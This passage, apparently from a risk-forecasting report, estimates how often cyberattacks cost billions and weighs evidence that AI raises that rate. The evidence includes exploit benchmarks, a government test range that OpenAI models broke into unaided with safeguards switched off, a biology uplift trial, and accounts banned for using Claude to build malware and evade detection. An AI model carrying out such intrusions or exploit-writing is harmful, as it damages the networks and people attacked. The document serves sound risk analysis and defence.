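Two worms are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. An exact 90% Poisson interval runs from 0.36 to 6.3 expected worms over the sixteen years. If we expected 0.36, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing two or more, and if we expected 6.3, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing two or fewer. Dividing by sixteen and converting to probabilities gives a chance of about 2% to 33% of at least one such worm in a year. The record is therefore consistent with average rates from one worm every 45 years to one every two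 and a half years.

The interval gets wider, relative to the estimate, as the threshold rises:

| Damage from one worm | Worms in 16 years | Estimated chance per year | Range compatible with the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $1 billion | 2 | 12% | 2% to 33% |
| At least $10 billion | 1 | 6% | 0.3% to 26% |
| At least $100 billion | 0 | None | 0% to 17% |

The last row uses a shortcut. At a rate of λ events a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. The upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, or 0.19 a year after sixteen years. (The Clopper–Pearson interval gave the same 17% after twenty years because its upper limit allows only a 2.5% chance of error, while this bound allows 5%.) Bringing the bound below 1% a year would take about 300 years without such a worm.

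Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat the two worms as independent when both used attack code from the same leak. If leaks of that quality are what matters, there has been one in sixteen years, so the middle row is the better guide to how often they happen.

### What the two worms cost

The counts also depend on uncertain damage estimates. The usual $10 billion estimate for NotPetya comes from Tom Bossert, the White House's homeland security adviser at the time, and nobody has published a calculation behind it. In its official statement of February 2018, the White House referred only to "billions of dollars in damage" (reported in Insurance Journal, 2018).

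Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study that explained its method, by Crosignani and colleagues (2023). Crosignani's team added up the losses that eight companies outside Ukraine had reported and got $1.8 billion. They then compared those companies' customers with similar firms that bought from none of the eight, and estimated that the customers had lost another $7.3 billion. The total of $9.1 billion is about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars.

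This estimate could be too high, because rivals picked up some of the lost sales and other sales were only delayed. It could also be too low, because it leaves out governments and Ukraine, where about 75% of the infections occurred. Adding Ukraine brings the total to roughly $17 billion. But Halstead and Righetti get only $2.6 billion worldwide when they start from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the worm cost 0.5% of the country's GDP and scale the cost per infection by each country's income. Even the losses that companies reported are hard to add up. The Irregular Warfare Initiative, a research group, gets $4.9 billion from the named victims, more than twice Crosignani's direct total.

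The damage from WannaCry is even harder to estimate. It infected about 230,000 computers, and the total would be around $4 billion if each had cost as much as a computer hit by NotPetya. That figure is an upper bound because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. Scaling up from the losses of England's National Health Service gives about $1 billion, but published estimates of those losses range from £5.9 million to £92 million. Halstead and Righetti give a range of $1–4 billion and say they have little confidence in the result.

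The low estimate for WannaCry's damage is exactly $1 billion, the threshold, so a slightly lower figure would reduce the number of worms at that level from two to one. It is unclear whether NotPetya belongs in the $10 billion row.

### Which events to count

Worms are a narrow reference class. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, collected every kind of cyber event that hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. He found 24 from 1998 to 2024, of which 22 reached $1 billion. Depending on what we count and where we start, the chance of a $1 billion event in a given year is anywhere from 12% to 74%:

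| What counts | Period | Events of at least $1 billion | Chance of at least one per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-damaging worms | 2009–2025 | 2 | 12% |
| All cyber events | 1998–2024 | 22 | 56% |
| All cyber events | 2009–2024 | 6 | 31% |
| Attacks only | 2009–2024 | 5 | 27% |
| Attacks only, with Jaguar Land Rover | 2023–2025 | 4 | 74% |

The last row adds the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which came after Johansmeyer's final event. This row is the least trustworthy, because choosing a three-year window after seeing that it was busy will produce a high rate. The cost estimates for two of its four attacks are also doubtful. Johansmeyer puts the 2023 MOVEit data theft at $1 billion, although the insurers he consulted all thought it had cost less. He also puts the 2024 attack on CDK, which supplies software to car dealers, at $1 billion, based on a report that dealers would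 lose nearly that much. Without those two attacks, the rate in the row for attacks since 2009 falls from 27% to 17%.

Three of the recent figures are worth checking, because they show how such numbers get made.

In 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the US health insurer UnitedHealth. Johansmeyer uses a loss of $1.6 billion, the top of a range estimated in April of that year. *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a total of $3.09 billion from UnitedHealth's year-end accounts, including $2.2 billion for the direct response and $867 million for disruption to the business. This total covers only the company's own loss. UnitedHealth also lent $9 billion to healthcare providers affected by the attack, which suggests how much trouble the attack caused elsewhere, though the loans are not themselves a loss.

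The analytics firm Parametrix estimated the losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage at $5.4 billion, while its rival Cyence estimated $1.7 billion. Johansmeyer prefers the lower figure, partly because total losses from other recent events were not much larger than insured losses. But one of those events, the Change Healthcare attack, cost about twice what he assumed, which weakens his argument. In any case, the outage was an accident, so it doesn't belong in a base rate for attacks.

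The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that classifies cyber incidents, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion (Hallam 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*). The centre gave a range of £1.6–2.1 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations (Wells 2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* lists components including lost production, rebuilding computer systems and interruptions at suppliers. Most of the older estimates lack a published range, a list of components, or both. But the centre produced the figure within two months of the attack, and Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* described it as the cost "so far".

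The right reference class depends on the forecast. Worms are the closest match for a claim about self-spreading software, such as Amodei's botnet. The wider class is better for a forecast that "a cyberattack will cost someone more than $1 billion next year", and it gives a probability of roughly one in five to one in three. Someone could make this second forecast without thinking that AI had changed anything.

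### Where the damage figures come from

The older events in Johansmeyer's collection are the costliest, and their figures are the least reliable. His 93 estimates come from 20 sources, many of them popular articles that rank the worst computer viruses without explaining where their numbers come from. Ten events have either a single estimate or several identical ones that were probably copied from one another. One of the five estimates for NotPetya is an off-the-cuff remark he made at an insurance workshop. He acknowledges these problems and invites others to improve the data.

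Many of the largest figures from before 2005 come from one security firm, Mi2g, which used a secret model and, according to its critics, profited from the attention its big numbers brought. Halstead and Righetti compare Mi2g's figures with an annual survey of US organisations by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI. Mi2g's figures imply that damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while losses in the survey grew 1.6-fold. At the survey's rate of growth, attacks in 2003 would have cost about $4 billion instead of Mi2g's $120 billion.

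Damage estimates for individual worms have the same problem. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. The creator of the Melissa worm admitted in a plea agreement to more than $80 million in damage, while a published estimate put it at over $1 billion. Conficker infected millions of computers, but its makers never used it for a significant attack. Johansmeyer's data still lists it at $9.1 billion, or $15.9 billion in 2025 dollars.

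Johansmeyer defends Mi2g and even suggests that criticism from other experts is a sign of its credibility, which is hard to follow. His better argument for tolerating high figures is that exaggeration only makes it harder for him to show that cyber disasters are manageable compared with natural ones, which cost $320 billion in 2024 alone. But exaggerated losses would inflate a base rate, because they push more events over the threshold.

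Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the pre-2005 figures were at least ten times too high. Dividing all those figures by ten reduces the number of events above $1 billion from 22 to 16, which lowers the yearly chance of such an event only from 56% to 45%. The number above $10 billion falls from ten to three, and the yearly chance from 31% to 11%. Bad data distorts the base rates most at the high thresholds, the ones that matter for warnings of unprecedented damage.

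Annual totals are no more reliable. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. Bitkom, a German industry association, estimates that German companies lost €211–271 billion to data theft, espionage and sabotage over twelve months. *German Cyber Attack Losses Now Come With A Range* (Hinton, 2026) explains that Bitkom gave a range for the first time because many companies can no longer tell whether anyone has attacked them. The share that could confirm a successful attack fell from 87% to 67% in a year, while the share that only suspected one rose from 10% to 29%.

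If Bitkom is right, cyberattacks already do "hundreds of billions" in damage every year in Germany alone. Anyone forecasting damage on that scale therefore has to specify whether they mean one event or a year's total, and whose total they will use.

### Why a few events dominate

NotPetya accounts for about 90% of the damage in Halstead and Righetti's base rate. In Johansmeyer's much longer list, the worms SoBig and MyDoom account for 41% of the damage from 24 events. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common enough to dominate the total.

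Insurance claims have the same pattern at a smaller scale. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a study of 69,683 claims in which half of those from large companies exceeded about $283,000 and the top 2.5% exceeded $22 million. The second threshold is 78 times the first, and claims above it are 20 times rarer, so claims become about five times rarer with each tenfold increase in size. Attacks since 2009 happen to give the same ratio, with five above $1 billion and one above $10 billion. When losses get ten times larger but only five times rarer, each tenfold step up in size adds twice as much to total losses as the step below it.

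The average of past losses is therefore a poor guide to expected losses. Suppose there has always been a 1% chance each year of a worm that causes $100 billion in damage. That risk would add $1 billion a year to expected losses, more than WannaCry and NotPetya together add to the yearly average over sixteen years. Yet there would be an 85% chance of no such worm appearing in those sixteen years.

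The ratio also gives a rough estimate for attacks larger than any on record. If attacks above $10 billion happen once in sixteen years and each tenfold increase in damage makes them five times rarer, attacks above $100 billion have about a 1.3% chance of happening each year, and attacks above $200 billion about 0.8%. These figures assume that the pattern continues beyond the data, which include at most six attacks above $1 billion. They are still more useful than an upper bound of 17%, but they will be too high if something limits the damage an attack can do.

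### How large could a worm get?

Halstead and Righetti look for that limit by asking how much worse the 2017 worms could have been. WannaCry contained a kill switch, apparently by mistake. Seven hours into the attack, a researcher registered a web address that the worm was checking, which stopped most of the damage. NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine.

WannaCry infections had been doubling about every 1.2 hours. If the worm had spread at that rate for another six hours, and damage had grown in step with infections, it would have reached 8 million computers and cost $66 billion. If it had continued for thirteen hours instead of six, it would have reached all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable computers and cost $3.9 trillion. Halstead and Righetti don't believe the larger figures. Defenders would have unplugged machines and installed updates, and a worm slows down as it runs out of computers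 to infect. Damage doesn't keep pace with infections either, because a company that has lost 10% of its computers may already have stopped work.

Two cruder methods extrapolate from NotPetya's effects in Ukraine to the whole world. A loss of 0.5% of world GDP would have been $408 billion. Replacing 5% of the world's 2 billion computers at $500 each would have cost $50 billion, although Halstead and Righetti's table gives $25 billion, apparently because of an arithmetic error.

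They give more weight to three scenarios, called Bashe, that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published in 2019. In each, an employee opens a malicious email attachment, and a worm spreads through the company's network and sends itself to everyone in the address books it finds. In the mildest scenario, it infects 250,000 companies and about 30 million computers. The loss is $85 billion, of which $50 billion is lost productivity and consumption, $8 billion is cleanup, $1 billion is extortion and $26 billion falls on other businesses. The other two scenarios assume that the worm works on nearly all devices instead of 43%, and in the worst it also deletes backups. The losses are $159 billion and $193 billion.

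Security has improved since 2017, so Halstead and Righetti treat about $150 billion, close to the middle scenario, as a rough upper bound for a worm today, a judgement that is partly open to question. Lloyd's assumes a cost of about $2,800 per infected computer in its mildest scenario, whereas Halstead and Righetti estimate $17,000 for NotPetya. At NotPetya's cost, the same 30 million computers would mean a loss of about $500 billion. Halstead and Righetti conclude instead that $17,000 is probably too high for a worm of that size, which is reasonable because cleaning up a million computers is cheaper per machine than cleaning up a thousand. A worm that spreads without anyone opening an email might also reach more computers than Lloyd's assumed, though modern security software could stop it sooner.

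The "hundreds of billions" in Amodei's warning is extraordinary compared with these figures. Even $200 billion, the least that phrase can mean, is twenty times the cost of NotPetya, eighty times the cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack, and more than the cost of the worst worm in Lloyd's scenarios. It also exceeds the total for the worst year in Johansmeyer's data, 2003, when several worms together supposedly cost $130 billion. Lloyd's has described larger losses from other kinds of attack, including a blackout in the north-eastern United States that costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion, and an attack on the financial system that costs $3.5 trillion over five years. There is no record of similar events from which to calculate a rate for any of these scenarios.

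### Has AI changed the rate?

The main objection to these base rates is that attackers caused nearly all the recorded damage without capable AI. If AI now lets many more people do what only states could do in 2017, then base rates drawn from those sixteen years no longer apply.

Cyber incident responders report a sharp change. Satter (2026), in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, reports that the Israeli security company Sygnia reached capacity in late October. Max Henderson, head of incident response at the consultancy Kroll, said the industry had changed more in six months than in the previous six years, and that every month of 2026 had brought more attacks than the last. Hinton (2026), in *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says*, notes that Kroll sells incident response and has a commercial interest in the trend.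 Data from the insurance broker Marsh also show a sharp rise in the incidents that businesses report (Claims Journal, *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows*, 2026).

The broader counts are mixed. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) cites the insurer Travelers' count of 7,561 organisations on criminals' leak sites in the first nine months of 2026, about 40% more than a year earlier. But US authorities published 16% fewer reports of data breaches in the first half of the year. The severity figures are also uncertain. The attackers who broke into the education platform Canvas claimed to have data on 275 million people, while public filings confirmed about 18,400. Several experts Stevenson interviewed thought AI was making familiar attacks cheaper and faster, which could greatly increase the number of ordinary attacks without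 making a $100 billion attack much more likely.

The objection has some historical support, because the rate has changed before. Johansmeyer counts 13 events with losses above $1 billion from 1998 to 2004, nearly two a year, and six in the sixteen years from 2009. The rate fell fivefold, or nearly threefold if we divide the older losses by ten. Halstead and Righetti attribute the decline in worms to better security. In the early years, individual hackers regularly released worms, some only to prove their skill, and there is no obvious reason to think such people have disappeared. If AI made them able to do this again, a fivefold rise would only return the rate to its earlier level.

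A forecaster should still start from the base rate, because they then have to state how large the change is and why. Someone who thinks the 40% rise in ransomware victims also applies to worms should raise the probability of a $1 billion worm from 12% to 16%. A fivefold rise in the rate gives 46%. The rough estimate for an attack above $200 billion is 0.8% a year. To think such an attack more likely than not within a year, a forecaster would have to believe that AI had multiplied the rate by about ninety, and even a 10% chance requires a fourteenfold increase.

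A year without a $1 billion worm should make a forecaster only somewhat more doubtful that the rate of such worms has risen fivefold. The chance of such a year is 88% at the old rate and would still be 54% at five times that rate, so seeing one shifts the odds against the fivefold rise by a factor of about 1.6.

Direct evidence about what AI adds can move the estimate faster. For worms, Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle is writing an "elite exploit", which is attack code that spreads without anyone clicking on anything, takes control of the computer and works against widely used software. When they asked specialists to assume that AI had largely removed this obstacle, the median estimate for a worm causing $10 billion in damage roughly tripled. AI also helps defenders find and fix the same weaknesses, but users take time to install the fixes. Halstead and Righetti therefore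 expect a more capable model to raise the risk for between two weeks and three months after its release, and they consider the effect after that unclear. A twelve-month forecast covers both periods, so the forecaster has to judge both how often new models will arrive and what each one can do.

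## Experiments on what AI adds to an attacker's abilities

Most of the direct evidence about what AI adds comes from two kinds of experiment. In a capability test, researchers give a model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and count how often it succeeds. In an uplift trial, they give people a task, let a randomly chosen half use AI, and compare the two groups' results.

Testers can run a capability test within days of getting a new model, but the test has no comparison group of people working without the model. A model that can break into a well-defended company adds a great deal to what a teenager can do but little to what an intelligence agency can do, because the agency could already break in. An uplift trial measures how much the model adds, though only for the kind of people who took part. It also takes months, and AI companies have usually replaced the tested models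 by the time researchers publish the results.

A one-year warning rests on a chain of four claims. A capability test helps show whether AI can do what the warning claims, and an uplift trial helps show whether the damage would have happened without AI. Neither measures how many people will try or how much damage they will do if they succeed.

### Writing exploits and finding flaws

To attack a computer through a software flaw, someone has to find the flaw and then write an exploit to take advantage of it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in both skills. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, supports the claim about exploits but leaves unclear how much better the model is in practice at finding flaws.

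For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index. Scores had been rising roughly along a straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview scored about as high as the line would have reached seven months later (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the line (1 to 5 months). Because the intervals overlap, the evidence that both models beat the trend is stronger than the evidence that Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by any particular margin. Some early comparisons had found the two models about equal, partly because testers had used an older version of Mythos Preview and partly because several benchmarks had become so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

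Halstead and Righetti cite a starker comparison from Anthropic's own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, released two months later, succeeded 181 times on the same flaws. Even so, none of Mythos Preview's published exploits has all the features of an elite exploit, the kind that a worm like NotPetya needs. The one that comes closest works against an operating system that few servers run.

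A forecaster who had extended the trend line would have expected this level of skill in November 2026, seven months after it arrived, which is a large error in a twelve-month forecast. One model above the line doesn't tell us whether the line has become steeper, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has evidence that it has. AISI rates hacking tasks by how long they take human experts and tracks the longest ones that models can complete. In May 2026 it estimated that this length doubles every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of 8, and the newest models were above both trends. At the new pace, the tasks would become almost six times longer in a year, compared with 2.8 times at the old pace. AISI calls such measures inexact, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily complete others that people find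 hard.

The number of serious flaws found has risen sharply, but some of the rise may come from more spending on the search rather than from a better model. Among 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had given selected defenders access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits to use it, and people who spend far more on looking will find more flaws even with an old model.

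Epoch AI cites two reasons to think older models could have found many of the same flaws. The security start-up AISLE says that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw that someone else has found may be much easier than finding it. The other reason is Mythos Preview's result on curl, widely used software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. However, curl is among the most heavily checked software in the world, so it may have few flaws left for even a much better model to find.

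Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. That would save human experts a lot of time, presumably attackers as well as defenders.

### A test on a better-defended network

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for a model to break into. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model improved most on these simulations, where an attack takes many steps. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that a newer version of the model completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved one in 3 of 10.

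The first of those ranges imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ones, and on 1 December 2026 it published results for the hardest so far, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

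*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's cyber range took five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing a median of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done on its earlier ranges. This makes it less likely that they were just repeating attacks they had seen in training.

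By the Clopper–Pearson method, twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 74% on this network. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve runs were against the same one. Running the test once against each of twelve different companies would have been far more informative.

The conditions also favoured the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The missing security team is probably the most important difference from an attack on a large company, since fifteen hours is a long time to go unnoticed. This difference matters less for the many small organisations that have nobody watching their networks.

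The progress of such models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", according to the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). In the invented example of a $10 billion attack, though, raising the chance that "AI can do it" from 80% to 100% raises the chance of the attack only from 4% to 5%. The low price could matter more, because the risk over a year depends heavily on the number of attempts, and a hundred attempts at $168 each would cost about $17,000.

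None of these tests measures how much better a particular kind of attacker would do with the model than without it. Halstead and Righetti define their danger point using a hypothetical study that would measure this. The point is reached if access to AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write elite exploits within three months of full-time work. The specialists they surveyed before Mythos did not expect such a result until the early 2030s. In biology, however, researchers have already run a large uplift trial.

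### A trial with 153 beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that is not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

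The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If we take 6.6% as the success rate without AI, the rate with AI could plausibly be from 1.6% to 17%.

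That range is too wide to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Both predictions were too high, but their ratio, 2.25, is inside the confidence interval.

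Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and in 21 of them more people completed the step with AI than without. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps within a task come in sequence, and a group that is ahead at one step tends to stay ahead at the next.

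To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and found that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They did this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance. Still, the upper limit suggests that an average improvement of much more than two and a half times is unlikely for beginners using mid-2025 models, whereas some warnings about AI and biology assume a far larger one.

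The models helped so little, despite outscoring experts on written biology tests, partly because they made mistakes. In the DNA task, they often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. Much of the work also depended on skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the participants who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least.

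A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes about DNA sequences, so the result of that task could change quickly. A better model would probably help less with handling cells without contaminating them, because that takes practice. The models in the trial were well over a year old by December 2026, and the participants had received only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

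The trial also doesn't show how much AI helps people who already have some training. The same model might help a biologist more than a beginner, because a biologist can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, or it might help less, because a biologist may not need it. The 5–7% success rates probably overstate what beginners could do outside the trial, with or without AI. The trial supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and it did not require participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. Someone working alone would have to get the laboratory and materials and join the tasks themselves.

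We can't apply the null result to cyberattacks, because a person in the laboratory had to understand the model's advice and carry it out by hand, while on Zero Energy the model did all the work itself. An attacker who can give such a model a target and leave it running doesn't need to understand its output, so the gap between a good test score and real-world ability is probably much smaller for hacking than for biology.

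### Who can use the model, and for what

A company's most capable model adds little to the risk as long as attackers cannot use it. Respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey thought that safeguards such as refusals would mainly stop less skilled attackers, and many worried that sophisticated attackers would steal a model and remove its safeguards. Open-weight models are an easier option for attackers, because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards.

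In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, roughly matched a leading model from February on narrow tasks, but on the longer cyber ranges it matched one from November 2025. The 7-month figure is therefore the better guide for an attack on a whole network. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so if the gap holds, an open-weight model that can break into Zero Energy will be available to download in about June 2027. That is well within the period that most current one-year warnings cover.

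Attackers also need a reason to cause damage on that scale. AI is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency, according to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). If the agency is using the British probability yardstick, "unlikely" means a 25–35% chance. Criminals who want money have little use for a worm that wrecks computers at random, and Halstead and Righetti expect them to prefer attacks on chosen victims. If they are right, more capable criminals would commit more ordinary extortion and occasionally cause accidents. Some survey respondents thought that less skilled attackers would be more likely to cause enormous damage unintentionally, because they target their attacks poorly.

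### The race between exploits and fixes

Defenders can use the same models, and Halstead and Righetti go through the steps of attack and defence to see whom AI helps at each:

| Step | Whom AI helps |
|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Attackers and defenders |
| Writing exploits | Attackers |
| Writing fixes | Defenders |
| Getting users to install fixes | Hardly anyone, which favours attackers for up to about three months |
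| Removing flaws before software goes on sale | Defenders, after about 6–12 months |

The first row depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. If they do, each fix also deprives attackers of a flaw they could use. If different models and methods turn up different flaws, defenders can fix thousands and still miss the one that an attacker has found.

How long the risk stays higher after a release depends mainly on how quickly users install fixes. Between 2008 and 2014, half of users took around 100 days to install a fix. Recent data are patchy, but Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of users of common software now do so within two weeks to three months, which matches their estimate for the period of higher risk. After the attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, owners had fixed 80% of the servers within 10 days and more than 92% within 23,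 but they had unusually good reason to hurry because attackers were already breaking in. Attacks on the slowest users can still cause a disaster. WannaCry and NotPetya both used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed about two months before the first attack and more than three months before the second.

Attackers can also learn from a fix where the flaw was, but they used to need days or weeks to turn that information into an exploit. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently fixed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the fix becoming available.

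A simple calculation shows how much this speed is worth. Suppose users install a fix at a steady rate and 90% of them have it after 30 days. The share of computers still exposed after t days is then

10^(−t/30)

An attacker who needs 14 days to write an exploit finds 34% of the computers still exposed, while one who needs an hour finds nearly all of them. The faster attacker also has about three times as much opportunity in total, counting the exposed computers on every remaining day. To cancel this advantage, users would have to install the fix on 90% of computers in about 10 days instead of 30. Epoch AI likewise expects that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, people would have to install fixes much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

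Defenders may also find it harder to use AI freely, as Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues in a blog post described in Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). For example, an attacker loses little if an AI agent's experiment fails, but a hospital can't let an agent alter its systems overnight to see whether anything breaks.

So far, the effect on defence has been easier to see than the effect on attacks. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that by early November 2026 technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in single updates and the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month, but experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though none used new kinds of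 weakness (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The record number of fixes helps only if people install them, which will be hard for companies that already struggled to install far fewer.

The more lasting benefit comes when developers use AI to remove flaws before releasing their software. Apple, Google and Microsoft each release a new operating system or major update about once a year. Halstead and Righetti therefore think defenders could plausibly start to benefit 6–12 months after capable AI tools become available, as newly checked software replaces the old. The benefit will take longer to reach devices that people rarely update or replace, such as the cameras and routers that make up most botnets.

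This timing also affects policies that give defenders a head start. Halstead and Righetti considered one in which selected software companies and security researchers get a model four months before its general release. Most users can install an existing fix in that time, but defenders first have to find the flaws and write the fixes. Four months is too short for a new generation of software to replace the old. Several of the survey respondents also doubted that a four-month head start would be enough.

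Halstead and Righetti recommend that AI developers deciding which test results should trigger extra precautions count expected costs up to about 6–12 months after a model's release. A longer period would include later effects, which are more uncertain and come when the balance may be shifting towards defenders. They add that there may be other reasons for the limit, unrelated to the balance between attack and defence. One plausible reason is that competitors catch up. If open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind, attackers could probably do much of the same harm with another model a year after a release, so the developer's original decision would no longer make much difference.

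The period of higher risk after a model's release doesn't match a calendar year. If companies release three much more capable models in 2027, and each raises the risk for three months without overlap, the risk will be higher for nine months of the year. If each raises it for only two weeks, the total will be six weeks. Any lasting benefit from a model released after June would begin in 2028 at the earliest, while the benefits from Mythos and the other 2026 models should arrive during 2027. A forecaster for 2027 therefore has to weigh the short-term danger from that year's models against the delayed benefits of the 2026 models.

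## AI-assisted attacks observed so far

A model that can break into any network does no damage until someone uses it that way. Companies that run AI models are well placed to see who does, because they can read their users' requests. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity using its model Claude between March 2025 and March 2026.

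### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

Anthropic's automated safeguards and its investigators found the accounts. Guru and colleagues matched each account's actions to ATT&CK, the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques. They recorded 13,873 actions involving 482 techniques.

Most of the users wanted help preparing an attack. About 67% used Claude to develop malware, and 65% used it to hide code from security software. Only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading between computers in a network the attacker has already entered. Techniques that ATT&CK groups under "impact", such as destroying data or disrupting services, made up 2.8% of the recorded actions. This is mildly reassuring about attacks that people carry out step by step, such as extorting a large company, but not about worms, because a worm's author does all the work in advance.

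Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. They assigned up to 35 points for the attacker's intent and skill, up to 35 for how much the model could help with the request, and up to 30 for actual or potential consequences. The share of accounts rated at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. They take this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier.

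The rise of 22.6 percentage points is too large to be chance. Its standard error would be about 3.4 points if each half of the year contributed half the accounts. But attackers may have changed less than the scores did. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Anthropic also released more capable models during the year, and since the score includes the model's ability to help, the same request might have scored higher in February 2026 than in April 2025. The mix of techniques, which doesn't depend on the score, moved in the same direction but only slightly. Attackers' use of Claude to list the user accounts on a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

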